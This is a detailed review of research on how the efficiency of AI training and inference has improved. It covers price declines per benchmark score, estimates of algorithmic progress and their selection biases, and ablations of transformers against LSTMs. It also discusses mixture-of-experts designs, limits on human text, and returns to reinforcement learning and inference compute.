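*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the price of reaching a given benchmark score changed over time. It combines archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used, which gives the price of running the whole benchmark. Among models that offered the best combination of score and price at their release, this price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimate was 4.7-fold a year, but the 90% interval ran from 0.7 to 32, which is consistent with no fall.

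Prices can also fall because of competition or cheaper chips. To limit the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can host, so no seller can charge much above cost. Prices for these models fell 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold on the two tests. Hardware of a given performance gets about 30% cheaper each year, and after adjusting for that, the researchers attributed a factor of about 3 to better algorithms.

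That factor applies only to the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the adjusted figure for GPQA Diamond is 0.85, a slight loss of efficiency, though the interval includes no change. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were optimising for speed or other abilities.

Some earlier estimates of price declines reached 1,000-fold a year because they were based on the price per token. Reasoning models may have a low price per token but generate many more tokens, so the price of a finished answer falls more slowly.

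### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Held constant | What falls | Yearly factor | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image-recognition accuracy | Training compute | 1.7 | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss | Training compute | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability score at the frontier | Training compute | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Score that another model has already reached | Training compute | 16–60 | 2–200 |
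| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score | Inference cost, adjusted for hardware | 3 | 1.4–7.9 |

The estimates differ partly because one is measured at constant loss and another at constant benchmark scores. Reasoning training and well-chosen examples can raise a benchmark score a great deal while hardly changing how well a model predicts ordinary text. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining and ends in 2023, so it leaves out the roughly tenfold compute saving that Epoch AI attributes to early reasoning models.

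Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower can distil a stronger model or use it to write training data. Estimates usually don't count the compute used to train the stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. But distillation may not explain the whole gap, because including distilled models hardly changed the *Rosetta Stone* estimate. This evidence is weak, since developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

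Using more compute at inference can make training look more efficient than it is. Scher checked his trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and cost more to run on the same tests, which offset some of the saving in training.

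The data problem affects every estimate in the table except the one for image recognition, where the training data stayed the same. In 2024, Ho and colleagues could not tell whether a model needed fewer tokens because it learned more from each one or because the tokens were better chosen. The distinction matters for forecasting because improvements in data may be harder to copy than improvements in algorithms, and may run out for different reasons.

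### The selection problem

Laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can make statistical estimates of progress too high or too low.

If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes to data some of the gains that came from methods, and its estimate of progress is too low. But laboratories with better methods might use less data, perhaps because they are already ahead and see no need to buy more. The fit would then understate how useful data is, and its estimate of progress would be too high. In Whitfill's simulation with true progress of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and the quality of methods produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

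Whitfill suspected that the 2024 estimate was too high. The scaling-law exponent for data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, which keep the method the same, but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. Estimating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so he calculated that the rate could be overstated about ninefold. Correcting for this would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years.

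Whitfill called this a first-pass estimate and noted that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. One is that Ho and colleagues generally left irreducible loss out of their fits. In the corrected scaling law, limited data accounts for only about 0.08 of a total loss of 1.98 at Chinchilla's size, so a 1% increase in data lowers total loss by about 0.015%. A fit without irreducible loss would treat 0.015 as the exponent, even with no selection. The omission would also shrink the measured yearly improvement, leaving the ratio of improvement to exponent much the same, and Ho and colleagues report that it did not change their halving times in practice. The ninefold figure is therefore weak evidence, although the selection problem behind it is real.

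Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, accepted in Epoch AI's newsletter that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that efficiency improves severalfold each year, because different methods and individual cases both point that way. For example, the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a test of general knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold improvement a year. The *Rosetta Stone* method also avoids much of the problem by estimating the value of compute within model families that share the same methods, but its results then depend on just 12 models. Whitfill would prefer to run experiments in which researchers set the compute and the algorithm themselves.

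### What the term includes

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that the usual figures combine several kinds of change that will not continue in the same way. He separates the core learning algorithm from methods for handling long documents, optimisation for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as reasoning that add abilities rather than efficiency. Apart from the transformer and the correction to how developers balance model size and data, he thinks the core algorithm's efficiency has improved by a factor of less than 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. Hardware optimisation is limited because a chip cannot be more than 100% busy.

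On this view, much of the 2024 estimate comes from a few old discoveries. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, laboratories that only build bigger transformers will appear to find better algorithms every year. Ablation experiments, which remove or replace one method at a time, support this explanation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that the halving time lengthens from 8 months to about 13 when compute is held at 10^18 FLOP, and that nearly all of the remaining progress comes from adopting the transformer.

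Byrnes also doubts a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year in 2025. Over seven years, that rate would compound to a factor of 16,000. Byrnes suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%, raising the share back to 60% might count as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though the extra chips were already counted in full as growth in compute.

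As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small language-model project by Andrej Karpathy that can train a model to match GPT-2 for $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisation and 8 from better data. Excluding hardware, the improvement is about 1.9-fold a year, and learning algorithms alone contribute about 1.3-fold a year. He picked the factors to fit the total, so the exercise shows only that his account is possible.

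One reader of the essay pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, not a seven-year average. Byrnes reworded the passage but still thought the claim implied an implausibly large total. Another reader listed more than a dozen methods used by DeepSeek and the Chinese laboratory Moonshot that the ablation experiments had not tested. One of the experimenters replied that they had set out only to explain Epoch AI's estimate, which ends in 2023. Byrnes has since raised his own figure for the core algorithm from 3–5 to 10.

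The sharpest disagreement was about whether reasoning training and synthetic data count as efficiency or belong in a separate category. One reader argued that they count as efficiency, since a small model with them can match a larger one without them. The reader is right when the goal is to forecast what a given budget will buy, but Byrnes's narrower definition is more useful for judging how many better learning algorithms remain to be found.

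### Which figure to use

A government needs the catch-up rate to estimate how soon a small group could train a model as capable as today's best. At 16 times a year, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 4 × 10^23 after two. The lower end of Scher's range seems safer to use than 60, because his median is less affected by outliers and the *Rosetta Stone* comparison gave about 10. Followers would progress more slowly than this if leading laboratories stopped them from learning from the outputs of those laboratories' models.

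The *Rosetta Stone* factor of 6 is the closest measurement of the progress a leading laboratory would make with a fixed amount of compute. It corresponds to about 0.3 capability units a year, or 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The choice of factor has a large effect on forecasts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the factor of 6 but uses a deliberately conservative total of 10 for the yearly growth of effective compute. Multiplying 6 by the paper's figures for better hardware (1.5) and higher investment (2.5) would give about 22.

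The 2024 estimate of 2.7 describes how pretraining improved up to 2023, while models were also growing, and it probably overstates what researchers would have achieved at a fixed scale. For budgeting for AI services, the figure to use is the fall in prices, a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The factor of about 3 from *The Price of Progress* is the better guide to how much more work the same chips will do.

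This last distinction matters for forecasts of AI systems speeding up their own development. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether automated research could keep accelerating without more chips or staff. Research kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations overall, but in none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Efficiency growth contributed more uncertainty than any other input. The model uses inference compute, which runs the automated researchers, but several of the studies it draws on measured savings in training compute. If the two kinds of efficiency grow at different rates, the simulations could be using the wrong rate.

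## Where past efficiency gains came from

The yearly factors in the previous section measure how fast efficiency improved, but they do not identify the methods responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the estimated 22,000-fold gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. They trained small models with old and new methods and compared the compute each needed. Most of the inventions saved little compute. Two changes account for most of the gain they could explain, and both became more valuable as developers used more compute. Improvements whose compute-equivalent gain varies with the amount of compute are called scale-dependent.

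### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablation experiments on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replacing one part at a time with an older version. They compared how much compute each variant of the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved.

| Newer method | What it changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer, not after | Where the network rescales its internal signals | 1.87 |
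| AdamW instead of SGD | How training turns errors into parameter adjustments | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the network represents word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The function that each layer applies to its signals | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of the adjustments changes during training | under 1.05 |

Multiplying these gains together overstates the total. The researchers built a "Retro Transformer" that reversed four of the post-2017 changes. Based on the individual gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language tasks before 2017. The predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They think modern parts suit one another, so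 replacing just one does more harm than the old part did in its original setting.

These combined gains come from curves fitted to many runs. Individual training runs give gains of 2.7 instead of 1.33, and 5.9 instead of 7.9. Both are still below the predictions, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

### Why the transformer's advantage grows

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. A transformer compares tokens with one another directly and can process a whole passage at once during training. To see how each design responds to compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million. They fitted this equation to the best results at each level of compute:

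L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated irreducible loss. A larger exponent α means loss falls faster as compute rises.

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

A tenfold increase in compute removes about 14% of the LSTM's reducible loss and 19% of the modern transformer's. The LSTM therefore needs a larger increase in compute to make the same improvement, and it falls further behind as the target loss gets lower.

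At a loss of 5.3, of which 3.4 is reducible, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. If the target for reducible loss falls to 2.5, a reduction by a factor of 1.36, the equation implies that compute must rise by a factor of 1.36^(1/α). That factor is about 98 for the LSTM and 27 for the transformer. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain therefore grows 3.6 times, to 29 on the fitted curves, even though the invention is the same at both targets.

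With these exponents, each tenfold rise in the transformer's compute multiplies the gap by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 77-fold gap at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared. Results from that year suggest a somewhat smaller gap. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares the first transformers with translation systems of similar quality that had used 20 to 50 times as much compute.

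The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes made after 2017 as independent of scale. This is reasonable over the range they tested, but a difference of 0.004 in the exponent would roughly double the gain over seven orders of magnitude. Small improvements may therefore have mattered more at the frontier than in these experiments.

### Dividing compute between size and data

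The other large change corrected how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most additional compute into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. The 2022 Chinchilla paper showed that the two should grow about equally.

The cost of following Kaplan's rule depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute saved by switching to the Chinchilla balance, which gives these results:

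| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters under Kaplan's rule | Tokens under Kaplan's rule | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 41 billion | 40 billion | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion | 140 billion | 18 |

Around 10^20 FLOP, the rule was nearly right. At 10^24 it would have produced an enormous model with hardly any data per parameter.

The formula uses the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 compute level that Gundlach and colleagues use, the original constants give a gain of 3.7 and the corrected ones about 2.3. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, but the rule used for many models is unknown.

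### Adding up the gains

At that 2023 compute level, the study accounts for a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM:

| Change | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The factors multiply, so each share is a share of the total's logarithm. The researchers set out to explain a 22,000-fold gain, which is 6.5 times the total. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many untested methods with small individual effects could account for the rest.

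Developers with little compute gained far less. At 10^16 FLOP, the total efficiency gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain expected from ten years of Moore's law.

The total of 3,360 comes from the current version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The abstract on the ICML 2026 website gives 6,930 for the same period, and Tadepalli uses that figure too. Forethought and Epoch AI cite totals above 20,000 from an earlier version that extrapolated to about 10^23 FLOP.

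The extrapolation is the study's main weakness. Its largest models used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. The researchers varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the estimated total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the ranking is more reliable than the total.

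The LSTM's exponent could also be too low because nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as thoroughly as transformers. Researchers similarly believed for a long time that SGD was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues left out dropout, which LSTM developers commonly used at the time, because their LSTM did better without it, so their baseline may have been stronger than real systems of the period.

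The gap also applies to the plain LSTM, but not to every network that reads text in sequence. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a later variant reaches a lower loss than transformers for the same training compute. The plain LSTM is still the right baseline for explaining progress since 2012, but older lines of work may still produce improvements.

### Progress without new inventions

When the benefit of an improvement depends on scale, the measured pace of progress depends on the baseline method. Suppose a laboratory keeps training the same mixture-of-experts transformer design and only multiplies its compute by 4.1 each year, the historical rate. The design's compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at a factor of 2 relative to an ordinary transformer.

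Most estimates in the previous section cannot distinguish such growth from new inventions. In their *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues assume that better methods raise capability by the same amount at every level of compute. They acknowledge that better methods might instead make each additional unit of compute more useful, but leave the size of that effect for future work. Their factor of 6 a year may therefore be too high for a laboratory whose compute has stopped growing.

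### Mixture-of-experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model store a great deal without using all its parameters on every token. Gundlach and colleagues took a constant twofold efficiency gain for this design from earlier studies rather than testing it themselves. Newer experiments suggest the gain is larger and grows with compute.

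Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. Their fitted formula predicts that a mixture-of-experts model with about 3% of its experts active is more than 7 times as compute-efficient as an ordinary model at 10^22 FLOP. To test it, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute.

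Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, estimate a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a more than 40-fold gain beyond 10^25. Their largest model had 3.7 billion parameters, so the second figure is a distant extrapolation. The two teams disagree considerably about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute. Doubling over five orders of magnitude means growing only about 15% for each tenfold rise in compute, which is slow compared with the growth of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

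Earlier studies had found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks as models grow. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to experiments that kept the experts at a fixed size and trained every model on the same number of tokens, which left the larger models undertrained. Whether the gain keeps growing with scale is still an open question in theory. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which it would not, because adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law and not its exponents. The measured savings also cover only arithmetic, and developers still need enough memory to hold all the experts.

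Using 7 instead of 2 for mixture-of-experts would raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000. The higher total would be misleading for the period up to 2023, because the better mixture-of-experts designs came later and matter more for progress since then.

### What improves at a fixed scale

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, measures progress without any growth in scale. Contestants race to train a model of about 124 million active parameters on eight H100 chips until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. Each record comes with its code and training logs.

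*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) reports that the contestants have reduced the compute needed about 30-fold. The paper treats the starting point, which imitates GPT-2, as the state of the art in 2019, so the gain averages about 1.6-fold a year over the seven years to 2026. Nearly all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Faster software contributed only about 1.1-fold over the whole contest.

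His team's study gives almost the same rate for models trained with 10^18 FLOP between 2012 and 2023, but partly by coincidence. Most of the progress in the study comes from the switch to transformers, which happened before the speedrun's starting point. For 2019 to 2023, when the two overlap, the study predicts a total gain of 2.85, while the speedrun rate implies 6.8. This suggests that the ablations missed useful methods and that many small improvements can add up to a large one.

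Some of the speedrun gains may not carry over to other models. Contestants optimise for one model size and one dataset, and the contest's founder expects some of their methods to fail at larger scales. But when contestants applied their methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the improvements were similar, though slightly smaller.

The speedrun also holds the data constant, which leaves out a large source of progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, 2026) combined model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP of compute, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. As in the ablations, the separate gains overstate the combined effect. They multiply to 44-fold, but moving from the 2019 combination to the 2025 one gained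 only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

The balance could be different for frontier models. Careful filtering helps small models most because they have little capacity to spare for poor text. Forethought cites evidence that filtering becomes harmful with enough compute, so its benefit would shrink with scale rather than grow. Some model improvements also save little compute but let developers train larger models without the run failing, and small-scale tests don't measure that benefit.

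*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares released models instead of running experiments. Training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. But the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. This is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that small developers gained little, because they measured the effect of better methods on pretraining loss at a given scale. A small model can also gain from better data, post-training and the outputs of stronger models.

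### If compute stops growing

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. If compute stays fixed, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM stops growing, and only new inventions can add to efficiency. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which researchers need compute for experiments. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. But the model assumes that software cannot accelerate its own improvement without more compute, so it cannot test whether that is true.

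The size of the slowdown depends on which fixed-scale evidence is more representative. Tadepalli calculates that the scale-independent improvements in Gundlach's study are only about 9% a year. The speedrun's rate is 60%, excluding gains from better data. That seems closer to what a determined research effort could achieve, since the ablations covered only a handful of methods. Either rate would be a sharp drop from a factor of 6 a year.

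Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also gives a more optimistic interpretation. Each level of compute may make a new set of methods worthwhile, and researchers would have little reason to pursue those methods earlier. For example, the fitted lines for LSTMs and modern transformers cross near 10^13 FLOP when extrapolated to lower compute, so a researcher limited to that budget would have seen no reason to switch. Sanderson and colleagues found a similar pattern in small experiments, where methods they expected to need scale performed worse than the baseline at first and matched it as the models grew.

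Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may be another example, because weak models solve too few tasks to learn much. Forethought thinks such training probably depends on scale but acknowledges that nobody has measured how its gain changes with compute. If the optimistic interpretation is right, freezing compute at a much higher level than today's could leave researchers with many unexplored methods, and progress might continue quickly for a while.

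The evidence for a slowdown is stronger because it rests on measured changes, while nobody can yet test methods that only work at larger scales. The slowdown might also be smaller outside pretraining. Epoch AI pointed out in early 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

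Forethought concludes that a government cap on the size of training runs would hold back progress for longer than older estimates imply, because better methods would erode the cap's effect more slowly. Governments would find it much harder to suppress algorithmic research while letting compute grow. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so researchers would be unlikely to overlook the transformer for long.

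## What returns the current methods still give

Putting more compute into pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference still improves models, but each further gain takes more compute than the last. The finite stock of human text limits pretraining, reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can grade, and extra inference compute makes every answer more expensive.

### Pretraining

In the scaling law, reducible loss falls as a power of compute if developers split the compute well between model size and data:

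reducible loss ∝ C^(−ab/(a + b))

Hoffmann and colleagues published exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, which imply that ten times the training compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. With the corrected exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, it removes about 34%.

In the three LLaMA families that Ho and colleagues used, ten times the compute raised capability by about 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 7 to 11 depending on the family. The frontier has recently gained about 15 points a year, so a tenfold increase in compute equals about seven or eight months of progress at that rate. By their conversion, the same increase makes the time horizon about four times as long. The LLaMA models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer designs may gain more or less from scale.

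Ten times the compute also requires about three times as much text. If text runs out, more compute can only enlarge the model. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, the limits on each cause about half of the reducible loss, so even an infinitely large model would remove only about half of it. A developer with unlimited text could get the same reduction with a little over 50 times the compute.

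### The stock of human text

In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted in *Will we run out of data?* that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. They revised the forecast in 2024, because carefully filtered web pages had proved to be good training material and models could learn from the same text several times. They estimated the stock of public human text, adjusted for quality and repetition, at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of the time continued, training datasets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032. In July 2026, *China's ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom* (Chen, 2026) reported Epoch AI's warning that public text could run out within six years, consistent with the later date.

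DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens, about a seventh of the central estimate of 300 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, using about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. That is more than 50 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025. But developers who want a model that is cheap to serve use many more tokens per parameter. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same text would run out at about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, a tenth as much compute.

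Repeating text helps up to a point. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted a formula for how much repeated text is worth. If a model trains on the same collection several times, the collection is worth the following multiple of its size in fresh text:

| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.6 times |
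| 40 | 15.2 times |
| Unlimited | 16.4 times |

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so multiplying it by these figures would count repetition twice. Better training procedures might extract more from the same data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens and penalised large parameter values far more heavily than usual, which discourages memorisation. They also averaged the predictions of several models. Together, these changes matched the standard method's performance with about a fifth of the data, though nobody knows whether the saving would be as large for frontier models.

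Models can also write training text. In Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 (2025), a model trained on ten passes over encyclopedia-style text answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 28.9% after one pass over ten rewritten versions of it. Rewriting presents known facts in new ways but does not add facts. Feiyang Kang and colleagues found in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) that training on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text could reach the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as training on web text alone, while training only on rephrased text was no faster.

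Models trained on the output of earlier models can get worse with each generation because rare material disappears. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this "model collapse" in *Nature* in 2024, in experiments that mostly replaced the human text with generated text. When Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original data and added generated text to it, the collapse did not occur. Developers keep their human text, so collapse is a smaller danger to them than the original result suggests.

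These substitutes make a sudden stop unlikely, but they require compute and engineering effort, which makes other uses of compute more attractive. Epoch AI argued, for example, that GPT-5 had a smaller training budget than GPT-4.5 because reasoning training then offered a better return. A very large model is also expensive after pretraining, both to serve and to train with reinforcement learning, which requires it to generate huge numbers of attempts. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5 and $10 for GPT-5, though prices are an imperfect guide to costs.

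### Reinforcement learning

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the grader scores two attempts 1 for success and the other six 0. The average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. The training procedure makes every token in the successful attempts slightly more likely and every token in the failed ones slightly less likely, in proportion to these differences. Training needs many attempts to isolate the good steps because each score applies to a whole attempt.

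Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how the gains grow. They described the success rate R on held-out mathematics problems with an S-shaped curve:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute that delivers half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the best recipe tested had a ceiling of about 61%. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run predicted the second half well.

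Most of the choices tested changed how quickly the model approached its performance ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling. Calculating the model's final outputs with higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model with about a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A plateau in one training run is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning has reached its limit, since a small technical fix or a stronger base model can produce further gains. These results also mean that pretraining still matters to developers who now spend most of their additional compute elsewhere.

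In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Zelin Tan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more from the same compute and the same number of tasks, although this advantage shrank as models grew. Reusing good tasks worked well, because the number of training steps mattered more than whether every task was new. Developers who pay hundreds or thousands of dollars per task can therefore keep benefiting from each one after the first round of attempts.

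### Ord's objection

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, doubts that reinforcement learning can replace pretraining as the main source of gains. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he points out that a model in pretraining learns from every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. He estimates that reinforcement learning yields between a thousand and a million times less information per unit of compute than pretraining.

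Even one bit is generous for hard tasks. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is:

H(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

An attempt graded pass or fail yields an average of one bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.14 bits at 2% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%. This helps explain why developers want a success rate of at least 2 or 3% before they train on a task. It also explains why longer tasks are a problem, since each attempt takes more compute but still yields only a pass or a fail.

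In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used OpenAI's published charts for its first reasoning models to compare the gains from inference and reinforcement learning compute. On a mathematics competition, 100 times the inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain. Earlier studies had found that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth about 100 times the pretraining compute. From these figures, Ord estimates that developers would need a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute.

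On this account, scaling up reinforcement learning seemed to take little extra compute because it started from almost nothing. When it uses 1% of training compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by 9%. When it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. xAI indicated in July 2025 that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Two months earlier, in *How far can reasoning models scale?*, Josh You of Epoch AI had forecast that reasoning training would stop growing tenfold every few months once it caught up with total training compute, and would then grow at the slower rate of the total.

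The information argument is weaker than it looks, because a model can't use most of the information in text. In the corrected scaling law, Chinchilla's loss of 1.98 includes 1.82 that no predictor could remove. Over 10,000 tokens, the total loss is about 29,000 bits, of which only about 2,300 are reducible. That is still far more than the one bit a grader provides, but much of it concerns names, dates and phrasing, while the grader's bit is about whether the model can do the task. John Schulman and Thinking Machines found in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that reinforcement learning worked as well when it adjusted only a very small set of added parameters as when it adjusted the whole model. A small amount of relevant information can evidently change what a model does with knowledge it already has.

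The estimate of a millionfold increase is also fragile because it rests on charts for one family of models and one competition. Khatri and colleagues showed that both the speed of the gains and their ceiling depend on the training recipe. The charts also cannot show the benefit of better training tasks, to which DeepSeek credited essentially all of its recent post-training gains. It is harder to answer Ord's point that developers can increase reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of the budget only once.

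Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Reasoning models did better with a few attempts, but the original base models solved more problems with hundreds. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) then trained a small model for much longer, and it solved some tasks that its base model failed on every attempt. This shows that reinforcement learning can extend a model's range, at least on some tasks. But much of its early benefit probably came from better reliability, which can't rise above 100%.

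### Inference compute

A model can use more inference compute by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts. With longer reasoning, accuracy typically rises by a similar amount for each tenfold increase in compute, until the score nears its maximum. Ord pointed out in *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart* (2025) that companies plot this as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which can hide how quickly the required compute grows. If each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points, going from 40% to 80% takes 100 times as much compute per answer.

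If attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem with probability p has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^k of solving it at least once in k attempts. At p = 5%, 14 attempts give about an even chance and 45 give 90%. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues tested an open-weight model on real software bugs, and the share it fixed at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Repeated attempts are useful only if something can pick out a correct one. Automated tests can do that for code, but when the researchers chose answers by majority vote in mathematics, the gains levelled off after about a hundred attempts.

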